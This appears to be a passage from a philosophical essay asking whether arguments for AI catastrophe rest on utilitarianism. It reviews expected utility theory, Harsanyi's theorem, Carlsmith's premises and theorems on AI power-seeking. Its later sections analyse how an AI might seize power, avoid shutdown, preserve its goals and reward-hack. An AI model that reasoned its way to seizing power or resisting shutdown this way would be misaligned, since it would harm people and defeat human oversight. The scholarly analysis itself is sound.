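
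A designer could set the reward equal to the total welfare of everyone affected. The machine would then pick B, as a utilitarian would, because the designer had written utilitarianism into its reward. Another designer could set the reward equal to the number of paperclips the machine has made, or the number of promises it has kept.

Roff also thinks that people who want AI to be "beneficial" have committed themselves to the greatest good for the greatest number, but the word doesn't imply this. Doctors want to benefit their patients, and most of them would not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. Roff is more convincing when she says that choosing a reward is a choice about values, and that engineers who treat it as a technicality make that choice without noticing. She also suggests sensible remedies, including constraints on what a machine may do and some way for it to register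 that it has "had enough" reward. A paperclip maximizer does resemble a utilitarian in two ways, since it rules out no act and never treats a result as good enough, and these remedies address both.

### From happiness to preference

Roff anticipates the objection that "utility" means different things in utilitarianism and in utility functions, and replies that the history "does not seem to bear this out". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, treated utility as a sign of preference. Roff traces that idea back to Bentham, who she says took a person's preferences to be whatever added to that person's happiness.

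In ordinary English, "utility" means usefulness (Broome, 1991). Bentham narrowed it to the tendency of a thing to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and people who judged actions by this standard became known as utilitarians. In the 1870s the economist W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's ideas into economics and wrote about prices and trade in terms of pleasure and pain.

According to Broome's *Modern utilitarianism*, economists in the first decades of the twentieth century began using "utility" to talk about preferences instead of pleasure, partly because they thought they could observe what people prefer but not how much pleasure they feel. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, recounts that Vilfredo Pareto and others, known as ordinalists, doubted that numerical utilities made sense and held that people's choices were the only secure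 basis for talk of utility. If you choose tea when you could have had coffee, we learn only that you rank tea higher. We can give tea 2 and coffee 1, or tea 90 and coffee −4, and the numbers mean the same thing.

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, still opened by describing the individual's effort "to obtain a maximum of utility", which sounds like Bentham. But they were asking what a person's choices reveal when the choices involve chance. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, like a lottery ticket. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give one standard list of conditions on a person's preferences among prospects:

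- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, she likes one at least as much as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes a first prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, then she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- **Independence.** If she prefers one prospect to another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both does not change her preference.
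- **Continuity.** If she prefers a first prospect to a second and the second to a third, then she would give up the second for a gamble between the first and the third, provided that the chance of the first is high enough. If that chance is low enough, she would keep the second.

The theorem is that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as though she had a number $u(x)$ for each outcome $x$ and were maximizing its expected value. She likes prospect $p$ at least as much as prospect $q$ exactly when

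$$\sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x)$$

The numbers are not unique. If $u$ describes her, so does any other function of the form

$$u'(x) = a\,u(x) + b, \qquad a > 0$$

and nothing else does. Temperature scales are like this. Fahrenheit differs from Celsius in the size of its degree and in where it puts zero, but both scales agree that the step from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20.

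To see what utility numbers mean, suppose Ann prefers outcome Z to Y and Y to X. We can set Z at 1 and X at 0 because the scale and the zero are arbitrary. Then we ask her for the smallest chance of Z, with X as the alternative, that she would accept in place of Y. If she says 60 percent, then Y has utility 0.6.

A utility of 0.6 for Y does not mean that Ann gets 0.6 units of happiness from it. Suppose Y is exactly halfway between X and Z in welfare, but Ann dislikes taking risks with her welfare. She will then want a better than even chance of Z before she gambles between X and Z, so her utility for Y will be above 0.5. The number therefore reflects both how good the outcomes are for her and how she feels about risk. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome uses the name "Bernoulli's Hypothesis" for the assumption that risk to a person's welfare is neutral, so that a sure hour of something good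 is exactly as good as a coin toss between two hours and none. He finds it implausible at first sight, but anyone who reads welfare straight off these numbers has to assume it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow distinguished this kind of utility from welfare in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes. We could square von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility numbers and describe the same person as maximizing the expected value of the square root of the new numbers. (Arrow must have had positive numbers in mind.) Their scale is more convenient, but in Arrow's view it had "nothing to do with welfare considerations". The distinction is also familiar in the LessWrong community, whose members the critics often suspect of utilitarianism. The LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory* warns readers that this kind of utility is meant to characterize decisions, not well-being.

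So the meaning of "utility" changed, just as "atom" stopped meaning something indivisible once physicists learned to split atoms. Roff is right that this has caused confusion. Broome thinks that many economists, and now some philosophers, have moved from one meaning to the other without noticing, and he urges philosophers to stop using "utility" for a person's good. But this confusion is possible only because the two meanings differ.

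### Adding Ann to Bob

Utilitarians need to add one person's welfare to another's, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities cannot be used for this. Suppose Ann's utilities for X, Y and Z are 0, 0.6 and 1, as before. Bob likes X best and Z least, and is indifferent between Y and an even chance of X or Z, so we can set his utilities at 1, 0.5 and 0. The total is then highest for Y. But the size of the unit is arbitrary, so we could equally multiply all Bob's numbers by 10, and then the total is highest for X.

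| | Ann | Bob | Sum | Bob × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Y has the highest sum with the original numbers, but X has the highest sum by far after the change. Bob's preferences are still the same. He likes X best, and he is indifferent between Y and a coin toss, since 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. He would make the same choices with either set of numbers, so we can't use his choices to determine which of the two sums is right.

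Giving everybody a scale from 0 to 1, as in the columns on the left, is a moral decision, and a doubtful one. If Ann is choosing between three medical treatments and Bob between three kinds of soup, the rule treats the gap between Ann's best and worst outcomes as equal to the gap between Bob's. To say that more is at stake for Ann, we need a fact about how much the outcomes matter to each of them, which the theorem does not supply.

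For a single machine the problem doesn't arise, because it has only one column of numbers and nobody else's to add to it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best case for a link between the two utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he used the theory of expected utility to defend the part of utilitarianism that says to add people's welfare together. Mill and Sidgwick had taken that part for granted, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think that Harsanyi's defence may be the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century. Broome, who states the argument in terms of what is better and not of what people prefer, gives it three premises:

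1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies them too.
3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that if all this is true, we can choose a utility function for each person so that the overall value of any prospect $x$ is the sum:

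$$V(x) = u_1(x) + u_2(x) + \cdots + u_n(x)$$

None of the premises mentions adding people together, so this is surprising. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it with fruit. Suppose Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and neither cares for coconuts. Compare two ways of tossing a coin. In the first, heads means that both get the fruit they like, and tails means that both get coconuts. In the second, heads means that Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails means that Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so the two tosses are equally good for each of them, and by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the second premise, overall value is an expected value. Writing Ann's fruit first, this gives

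$$\tfrac12 V(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{coconut, coconut}) = \tfrac12 V(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

Put the value of coconuts for both at zero and double both sides, and we get

$$V(\text{apple, strawberry}) = V(\text{apple, coconut}) + V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

Pleasing both of them is worth exactly as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone. When the options differ only in Ann's fruit, the third premise makes the overall ranking follow hers, so the value of pleasing Ann alone is her utility multiplied by some weight. Likewise, the value of pleasing Bob alone is his utility multiplied by a weight of his own.

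People have disputed the premises. In the first coin toss Ann and Bob always end up equally well off, and in the second one of them always does better than the other. Anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself will prefer the first toss and reject the third premise. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. If there is only one apple, and giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, then expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it cannot be better than handing it to Ann. Many people think the toss is better, because it is fairer.

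The objection that has caused the most argument grants the premises. Amartya Sen, also an economist, pointed out that the theorem gives us a sum of utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, while a utilitarian wants a sum of welfare. Take the two distributions of welfare from earlier, one of 10, 10 and 10 and the other of 20, 11 and 1. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of her welfare, so that risks to welfare are bad for people. The sums of utility are then

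$$\sqrt{10}+\sqrt{10}+\sqrt{10} \approx 9.49 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{20}+\sqrt{11}+\sqrt{1} \approx 8.79$$

The first distribution comes out better, although it has less total welfare. This fits all of Harsanyi's premises, but it is prioritarianism, not utilitarianism. Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Sen concluded, in words Mongin (1994) quotes, that there was still "a need for an axiomatic derivation of utilitarianism despite Harsanyi's theorems". John Weymark later formalized the objection.

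The weights in Harsanyi's theorem also depend on how we scale each person's utility function. If we multiply Bob's numbers by 10, we have to divide his weight by 10 to keep the same overall ranking. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, list this dependence among Sen's main objections. So the theorem alone does not show that everyone counts equally. To get that, we have to be able to compare Ann's welfare with Bob's, and then add the principle that swapping their welfare levels makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

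Harsanyi never appreciated Sen's point. He thought someone who added up people's utilities but refused to call them welfare was a utilitarian in disguise, and called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Broome thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi, because he argued as if the function's name showed what it measured.

Broome offers a better argument on Harsanyi's behalf. Saying that one gain in welfare is twice as big as another plausibly means that it counts for twice as much when we weigh the two in deciding what is better. Utility is defined to capture how we weigh gains when judging risks to a single person. If Harsanyi's premises are true, the same numbers also determine how we should weigh gains to different people, which makes it much more natural to treat utility as the measure of welfare. Broome adds that prioritarians can still reject this, but they then need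 another account of what a quantity of welfare is.

Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, goes further in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" had no precise scale, so there was no exact doctrine for Harsanyi to have missed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice as big" could mean twice the length or twice the volume until someone chooses a measure. On this view, Harsanyi proposed one reasonable way to set the scale, and Sen was wrong to think that Harsanyi had mistaken one quantity for another.

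The argument has continued. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) start with an independent utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They show that any observer who meets those conditions ranks outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but does not think it settles the matter in Harsanyi's favour.

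Suppose, though, that Harsanyi was right about everything. His theorem would then support a much stronger version of Roff's remark about "beneficial" AI. If designers want a machine to maximize expected utility and never to pass over a prospect that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, they are committed to a weighted sum of people's utilities, even if they know nothing of utilitarianism. This is a serious result about the machine they want to build, but it does not carry over to the one they fear. A paperclip maximizer can meet the conditions of expected utility theory, but it violates the third premise whenever it could make one more paperclip by making everyone worse off. The theorem does not hold without that premise, which is the one that requires concern for people.

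### A utility function for someone who keeps her promises

Even people who reject utilitarianism outright can have utility functions. Suppose that Ruth has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. She could do slightly more good by breaking the promise and volunteering at a food bank, 11 units against 10, and she keeps it anyway because she thinks that one should. If we attach utility only to the good done, we get her wrong. But we can attach it to the act and the outcome together, and take off 100 for every promise that Ruth breaks:

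$$u(\text{keep}) = 10 \qquad\qquad u(\text{break}) = 11 - 100 = -89$$

This function describes her choice correctly. It can also account for Ruth's refusal to break a promise of her own even to stop two other people from breaking theirs, which seems especially hard to reconcile with maximizing. Since the function counts only Ruth's broken promises, keeping hers still scores highest.

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, propose that an AI's utility function should score a whole transition, from the starting state through the action to the outcome, because people care how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. Despite the paper's title, they think classical utilitarianism is an unsafe basis for such a function. A machine told to make all people flourish might secretly kill people until only a few remained, all flourishing and unaware of the killings.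 They treat utilitarianism as one possible basis for a utility function, which makes sense only if a utility function can have other bases.

The translation does not make Ruth a utilitarian, or even a consequentialist. We chose the figure of 100 to fit her behavior, and she did not use it to decide what to do. If you asked her why she turned up on Saturday, she would say she had promised.

With a short list of outcomes and no risk, a utility function can represent any ranking, because we can number the items from worst to best. When outcomes are uncertain, the person's preferences have to meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and some moral views break them. Suppose Ruth also thinks that no good could justify taking any chance of killing an innocent person. The continuity condition requires her to accept some chance, however tiny, for a large enough benefit. We could try to represent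 her view with a huge penalty. If the benefit counts as 1 and killing someone counts as minus a million, the function has her refuse a gamble with a one in a thousand chance of a death. But it also has her accept a one in ten million chance, which she wouldn't, and any larger finite penalty would still have her accept some smaller chance.

Another exception, besides absolute rules, is a view Broome mentions that ranks distributions of welfare by how well off the worst-off person is, breaking ties by the second worst-off person, and so on up. No set of numbers represents that ranking. But few people hold their rules as absolutely as Ruth holds the one about killing. People who drive to a party accept a very small chance of killing a pedestrian on the way, and most of them aren't utilitarians.

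A utility function can therefore describe Ruth when she keeps her promises just as well as it describes the paperclip maximizer. If we know only that a machine has a utility function, we can't tell whether it is a utilitarian, and we can tell much less than we might have hoped about whether it is dangerous.

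## What the risk argument assumes, premise by premise

If the risk argument has a utilitarian premise, writing the argument out in full should reveal it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so in a 2021 report, and Thorstad restates his version as six premises about what will happen by 2070. The premises make empirical claims about technology and society, psychological claims about what machines will want and do, and evaluative claims about what would be good or bad.

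| Premise | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents. | Empirical |
| Incentives | People will have strong incentives to build them. | Empirical |
| Alignment Difficulty | Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. | Empirical and psychological |
| Power-Seeking | Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways. | Psychological |
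| Disempowerment | This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power. | Empirical |
| Catastrophe | That loss would be an existential catastrophe. | Evaluative |

Every premise above the last row is a prediction. Someone could accept all five predictions and still deny that the outcome would be a catastrophe, perhaps because they think machines would be worthier heirs to the planet than we are. So if the argument relies on a moral theory, it most likely does so in the catastrophe premise. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists three things that might make a takeover catastrophic: the loss of control itself, what the machine goes on to do with the world, and what it does to people in order to win. Moral views differ over how bad each of these would be, but someone who isn't a utilitarian could still fear all three.

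The word "misaligned" could also bring in a moral theory unnoticed. According to Thorstad, Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives, which is a factual claim about engineers and machines. The philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call a machine's goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". This is a value judgment, but a Kantian, a Catholic or an egoist could make it. The definition would presuppose utilitarianism only if "undesirable" meant "falling short of the greatest total welfare", and by that standard nearly every human being would be misaligned too.

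### From useful to catastrophic

Instrumental convergence supports the premise about power-seeking, but Thorstad thinks the argument needs a very strong version of the claim. He divides Bostrom's statement into Goal Realization (certain things would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents will pursue those things). Even Goal Pursuit isn't enough for Carlsmith's conclusion. Thorstad pursues money, for example, in that he hopes his employer will pay him every month, and this is harmless. The argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things to a point where their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Very few people want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing, not just because we would fail.

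A small calculation shows what separates these claims. Suppose that reaching its goal is worth 1 to an agent. Without seizing power it has a 0.5 chance of success, and with power it has a 0.9 chance. Seizing power means harming people, which costs the agent *w* by its own measure. The expected values are

$$\text{refrain: } 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{seize: } 0.9 - w$$

so the agent seizes power only if *w* is less than 0.4. Power raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 whatever *w* is, so Goal Realization is true of every agent in the example. An agent with a *w* of 0.3 takes power, and an agent with a *w* of 0.5 leaves it alone, though it would find power just as useful.

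Anything that makes the agent reluctant to harm people can contribute to *w*, including pity, respect for rights, fear of God, or a non-moral motive such as a dislike of noise. A utilitarian machine would set *w* by the welfare that people lose, but the risk argument needs *w* to be small, however it is set.

The argument also assumes that the attempt is likely to work. Suppose the bid for power succeeds with probability *q*, and that if it fails, people shut the agent down and it gets nothing. Trying to seize power is then worth $0.9q - w$. An agent with no scruples will try only if *q* is above about 0.56, and one with a *w* of 0.1 will try only if *q* is above about 0.67. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a similar point about himself. He grants that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because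 he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

Thorstad suggests two ways in which a machine could be misaligned badly enough to matter. (A machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned as well, but harmless.) One is "catastrophic underweighting", which in the example means that *w* is much too small. The other is "rapid swamping", which means that the prize is so large that it outweighs a scruple of respectable size. If the goal is worth *S* instead of 1, the agent compares $0.5S$ with $0.9S - w$, and it seizes power whenever

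$$w < 0.4\,S$$

A machine that would give up 500 paperclips to avoid harming people will refrain if it stands to make 1,000 paperclips, because the threshold is then 400. If it stands to make 10,000, the threshold is 4,000, and it will harm them. Since there is no natural limit to how many paperclips it could want, any fixed scruple fails at some point. A scruple that grew with the stakes would hold, as would a rule that no number of paperclips could outweigh.

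None of this implies that the agent ought to seize power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Pressing it would make his intentions coherent. Philosophers who think our reasons come from our desires may have to say that he ought to press it, while those who think our reasons come from what is valuable will deny this. Both groups can agree that he is about to press the button, and the risk argument depends only on this kind of prediction.

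One reason to expect advanced machines to have weak scruples is that engineers often reward a machine for something that is only roughly what they want, which leaves room for reward hacking. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view and put a bucket over its head. He also quotes a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. Another reason is that a goal that works well in training may work badly elsewhere. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys, and when there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

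Thorstad replies that the machines in the real examples were very simple, and that one able to disempower humanity would understand instructions better than they did. He put Russell's scenario to the language model GPT-4o, which refused to give anyone tumours and gave sensible reasons. A system's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of how it would act, and a machine can understand a moral reason without acting on it. But he is right that a few such examples don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is a disagreement about how well training works, and utilitarians could take either side.

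### Changing the final goal

If the argument depended on welfare or impartiality, it should fail when we give the machine a goal that involves neither. We can test this with five final goals, starting with the paperclips.

| Final goal | Would power over people help? | Does it value welfare? | Does it count everyone equally? | Does the argument go through? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Yes | No | No | Yes |
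| The machine's own survival, for as long as possible | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The glory of one nation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The greatest total welfare | Often | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Never telling a lie | Hardly | No | No | No |

The machine whose goal is to survive has as much use for energy, and as much reason to avoid being switched off, as the paperclip maximizer. The nationalist machine will seek armies, factories and perhaps a space programme, and other nations will be obstacles to its goal. Neither machine gives everyone's interests equal weight, as utilitarianism requires, and the nationalist machine explicitly favours one nation.

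The argument works less well for a utilitarian machine, whose goal is the greatest total welfare, than for the other power-seekers. Such a machine would take over if it expected to run things much better than we do, or if it could replace us with a larger and happier population, and either outcome might be bad for us. But its goal also gives it a reason not to hurt people, since every injury lowers total welfare. Part of *w* in the calculation above therefore comes from its goal, while the paperclip maximizer has no *w* unless something other than its goal supplies one.

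An AI whose only goal is never to lie can fully achieve it by saying nothing or by letting someone switch it off, so it has almost no use for power. Someone might reprogram it to lie, but shutting down would be an easier precaution than taking over the world. Suppose its goal is instead that nobody ever lies. It would then need to monitor every conversation on earth, and the surest way to prevent lies may be to kill everyone who could tell one. Both goals are about honesty, and neither mentions welfare. They differ because the first concerns only the AI's own conduct, while the second concerns the whole world and the AI can always do a little more to achieve it.

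The same is true of goals about welfare. A machine whose goal is never to injure anyone itself has little need for power, but one whose goal is to minimize injury everywhere has a great need for it. So the argument assumes that the machine's goal is an open-ended outcome and that the moral constraints on its actions are weak.

The argument also doesn't apply to some small goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Improving her mind or hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Being in a hurry doesn't make Sia safe by itself, since the system in Russell's story was in a hurry too. But Sia can already fetch the milk, while that system couldn't yet cure cancer, so taking control of people was its quickest route to a cure.

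### What the power-seeking theorem proves

If an argument goes through goals one by one, readers may suspect that it includes only the convenient ones. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to count all possible goals instead. They study reinforcement learning with a finite number of states and assume that the agent follows the best, or optimal, policy. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends this assumption as a reasonable way to formalize the idea of a highly intelligent agent.

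In one of their toy environments, the agent starts in the middle and can move left into one room, move right into another, or shut down, and it can't reverse its choice. Simplifying a little, the agent can end up permanently in one of four states: one in the left room, two in the right room, and shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states, with every other state getting 0. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward goes wherever the 4 is. The 4 is on shutdown in 6 of the 24 cases, in the left room in 6, and in the right room in 12, so the agent avoids shutdown in 18.

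We can do the same with any set of rewards. Turner and colleagues show that, in environments with the right kind of symmetry, most ways of assigning the same rewards make it optimal to keep options open. They call the full set of possible assignments an "orbit". In the toy environment, they proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of every orbit, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raised that minimum to three-quarters. Turner and Tadepalli add that in the game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

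Their definition of power is an average too. Write $V^*(s,\gamma)$ for the value of state *s* to an agent that acts optimally from there on with discount factor γ, and $R(s)$ for the reward in *s* itself. Then

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E\big[\,V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves only what the agent can get in future, and the fraction in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, with γ close to 1, shutdown has a power of 2.5, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the right room the agent can take the better of two places, which averages about 3.33. On this definition, a state is powerful if we would expect an agent with an unknown goal to do well from there.

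The theorem therefore assumes an optimal agent, a reward attached to each state, and an environment in which some choices lead to a copy of the options that other choices offer, plus more. It assumes nothing about what the rewards represent. If they measured welfare, reassigning them among the states would turn a utilitarian reward function into one that is clearly not utilitarian, and both would count equally in the theorem.

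Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they give little argument for this step. An agent might keep its options open in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Avoiding shutdown also matters mainly if a machine is already trying to take over, since it explains why we couldn't just unplug the machine but not why it would try.

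He also thinks the result depends on how we model the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states where the agent can move around freely but only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, we can make dangerous machines safe by giving them access to Dreamland. If we reply that a clever machine would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, we have stopped counting states, which the argument that machines will avoid shutdown relied on. This is a good dilemma. It doesn't affect the ordinary point that an agent with something left to do has a reason to keep running, but it suggests that the theorem adds less to that point than its numbers imply.

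Thorstad's remaining objection is about what "most" means. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a reward of 3 and no other state more than 2. Most ways of reassigning those rewards among the states would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the rewards it has, and so prefers shutdown. The reassigned versions are informative only if it could easily have had one of them. Thorstad says that he would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her, and that it isn't luck that he has these values rather than the reverse. Listing more crimes he could commit against her would hardly make him more likely to commit one.

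The strength of this reply depends on whether training gives machines values as reliably as an upbringing gives them to people, and Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment denies that it does. Still, the reply places the burden of proof fairly. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the machines, and that they consider agents without much moral understanding or motivation. He finds too little morality in the model, which is nearly the opposite of the critics' charge that it contains too much of one kind.

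### Random desires

Gallow takes the idea of an unknown goal more literally. He grants that Sia has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires, though he doubts that training a machine for a task would leave its desires so unconstrained. The draw favours no possible future in advance, and learning how much Sia likes one future gives us no information about how much she likes another. She might want a better world, more digits of pi, or the Nike symbol on the face of the moon. Gallow then works out what she would choose if she maximized expected utility.

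Gallow proves that when Sia makes a single choice between two acts, such as seizing the world's resources and dancing the Macarena, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, however we set up the choice. This is less damaging to the risk argument than it sounds, because power is useful for what you can do with it afterwards. We should therefore look for its effects in sequences of choices, where Gallow does find some biases.

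Suppose Sia can take prize A today, or wait and choose one of four other prizes. If her desires for the five prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, each prize has a one in five chance of being the one she likes best, so she waits with probability 0.8. In general, she leans towards choices that lead to more choices. She also leans towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will pick between A and B tomorrow, but can first change her desires in a way that guarantees she'll pick A. If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever she likes better. Because she may care about the change itself, there are three possible futures: she keeps her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets A. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with probability two-thirds. Finally, she leans towards acts that leave less to chance.

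But a preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because only playing can lead to more choices. A bias toward an option also need not make that option probable. People asked to pick a number up to a billion will choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but both answers are unlikely. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth in it but is "mostly false", and that it gives only weak support to Bostrom's fear that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

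This conclusion depends partly on allowing Sia to have desires about her own acts as well as their consequences. If she might dislike seizing resources as strongly as she likes anything else, their usefulness can't make it much more likely that she will seize them. This is reasonable to allow for an agent we know nothing about, but we know that the paperclip maximizer cares only about paperclips. Gallow's result is therefore a reason for caution in generalizing from the paperclip maximizer to superintelligent agents in general.

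### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney thinks there is "something importantly right" in the idea that Gallow and Thorstad criticize, and tries to prove as much of it as he can. He also uses a randomly generated agent, but assumes less about how its goals are distributed. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no set of goals is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He assigns the agent utilities over final outcomes only. He defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one situation lets you guarantee rain or guarantee sunshine, and another only lets you toss a coin between them, you have more power in the first, since you could toss a coin there too.

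"A wider range" can mean several things, and Tarsney proves a different result for each. The table compares situation A, where the agent has more power, with situation B.

| Situation A offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| every lottery that B offers, and some others | More likely to choose A than B |
| lotteries that go beyond those in B in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
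| a copy of B's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and some others | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| lotteries that go beyond such a copy in every direction | More likely to choose A than B |

These results cover some of the items on Bostrom's list. A living agent can choose to do nothing, which has the same effect as being dead, so survival gives it roughly every lottery that death does and more. Free information never takes an option away, because the agent can ignore it. Since a situation that is better in every direction gives the agent more expected utility, it will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

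Most real choices aren't like this, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can cover every case and still predict what a random agent will choose. Which of two abilities gives an agent more power can depend on what it wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The boost lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, and values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, and values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0, gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost.

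The difficulty disappears for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Every agent that maximizes expected utility ranks absolute power at least as high as any other situation, and most would prefer it to what they have. So instrumental convergence is a useful guide to how a future machine would behave if it could come close to controlling everything, but it may be a poor one if the machine will live among many rivals and none of them could come close to that. Tarsney doesn't claim to know which to expect, and he says that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

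He also defines power carefully. If some friends ordering a pizza all want the same toppings, and each would meekly give way if another suggested something else, then each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody has lost any. One agent's gain in power is another's loss only when power is scarce, which usually means the agents want different things. The risk argument therefore has to add the premise that the machine will want something we don't.

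Tarsney also considers agents with "non-consequentialist" preferences. A machine might be so averse to seeking power that it wouldn't do so even when power would serve its other goals. This means we can't be certain what any agent will do. But he suggests that if we know nothing about a machine's basic preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. These possibilities would then offset each other, and power's usefulness would still make the machine more likely to seek it than to avoid it. This is plausible for a mind nobody designed, but less so for a commercial product whose designers want it to leave power alone and test it for that, so Thorstad's complaint about ignoring the designers has some force here. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real machines will have random goals.

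### Could the machine just give up its goal?

Bostrom's list includes the claim that agents will protect their final goals from change. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They claim that an agent that drops a goal has not failed in means-rationality, because it has not failed to take a required means to any goal it has.

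Suppose Nora wants to finish building a boat, which will take her until Friday. On Monday evening she lets a hypnotist remove that wish. On Friday there is no boat, but she no longer wants one, so she isn't neglecting a goal of hers. She did want one on Monday, but nobody could have expected her to finish it that day. There seems to be no day on which she fails to do what her goal requires.

The obvious reply is that on Monday evening she fails to take a necessary means to her end, which is keeping her wish for the boat. She still wants the boat, and she can see that it won't get built if she goes to the hypnotist. Southan and colleagues answer that a goal is a special kind of means, because anyone who loses it also loses the end it served. If I throw away my food, I may starve, but if I could throw away my need to eat as well, losing the food would do me no harm.

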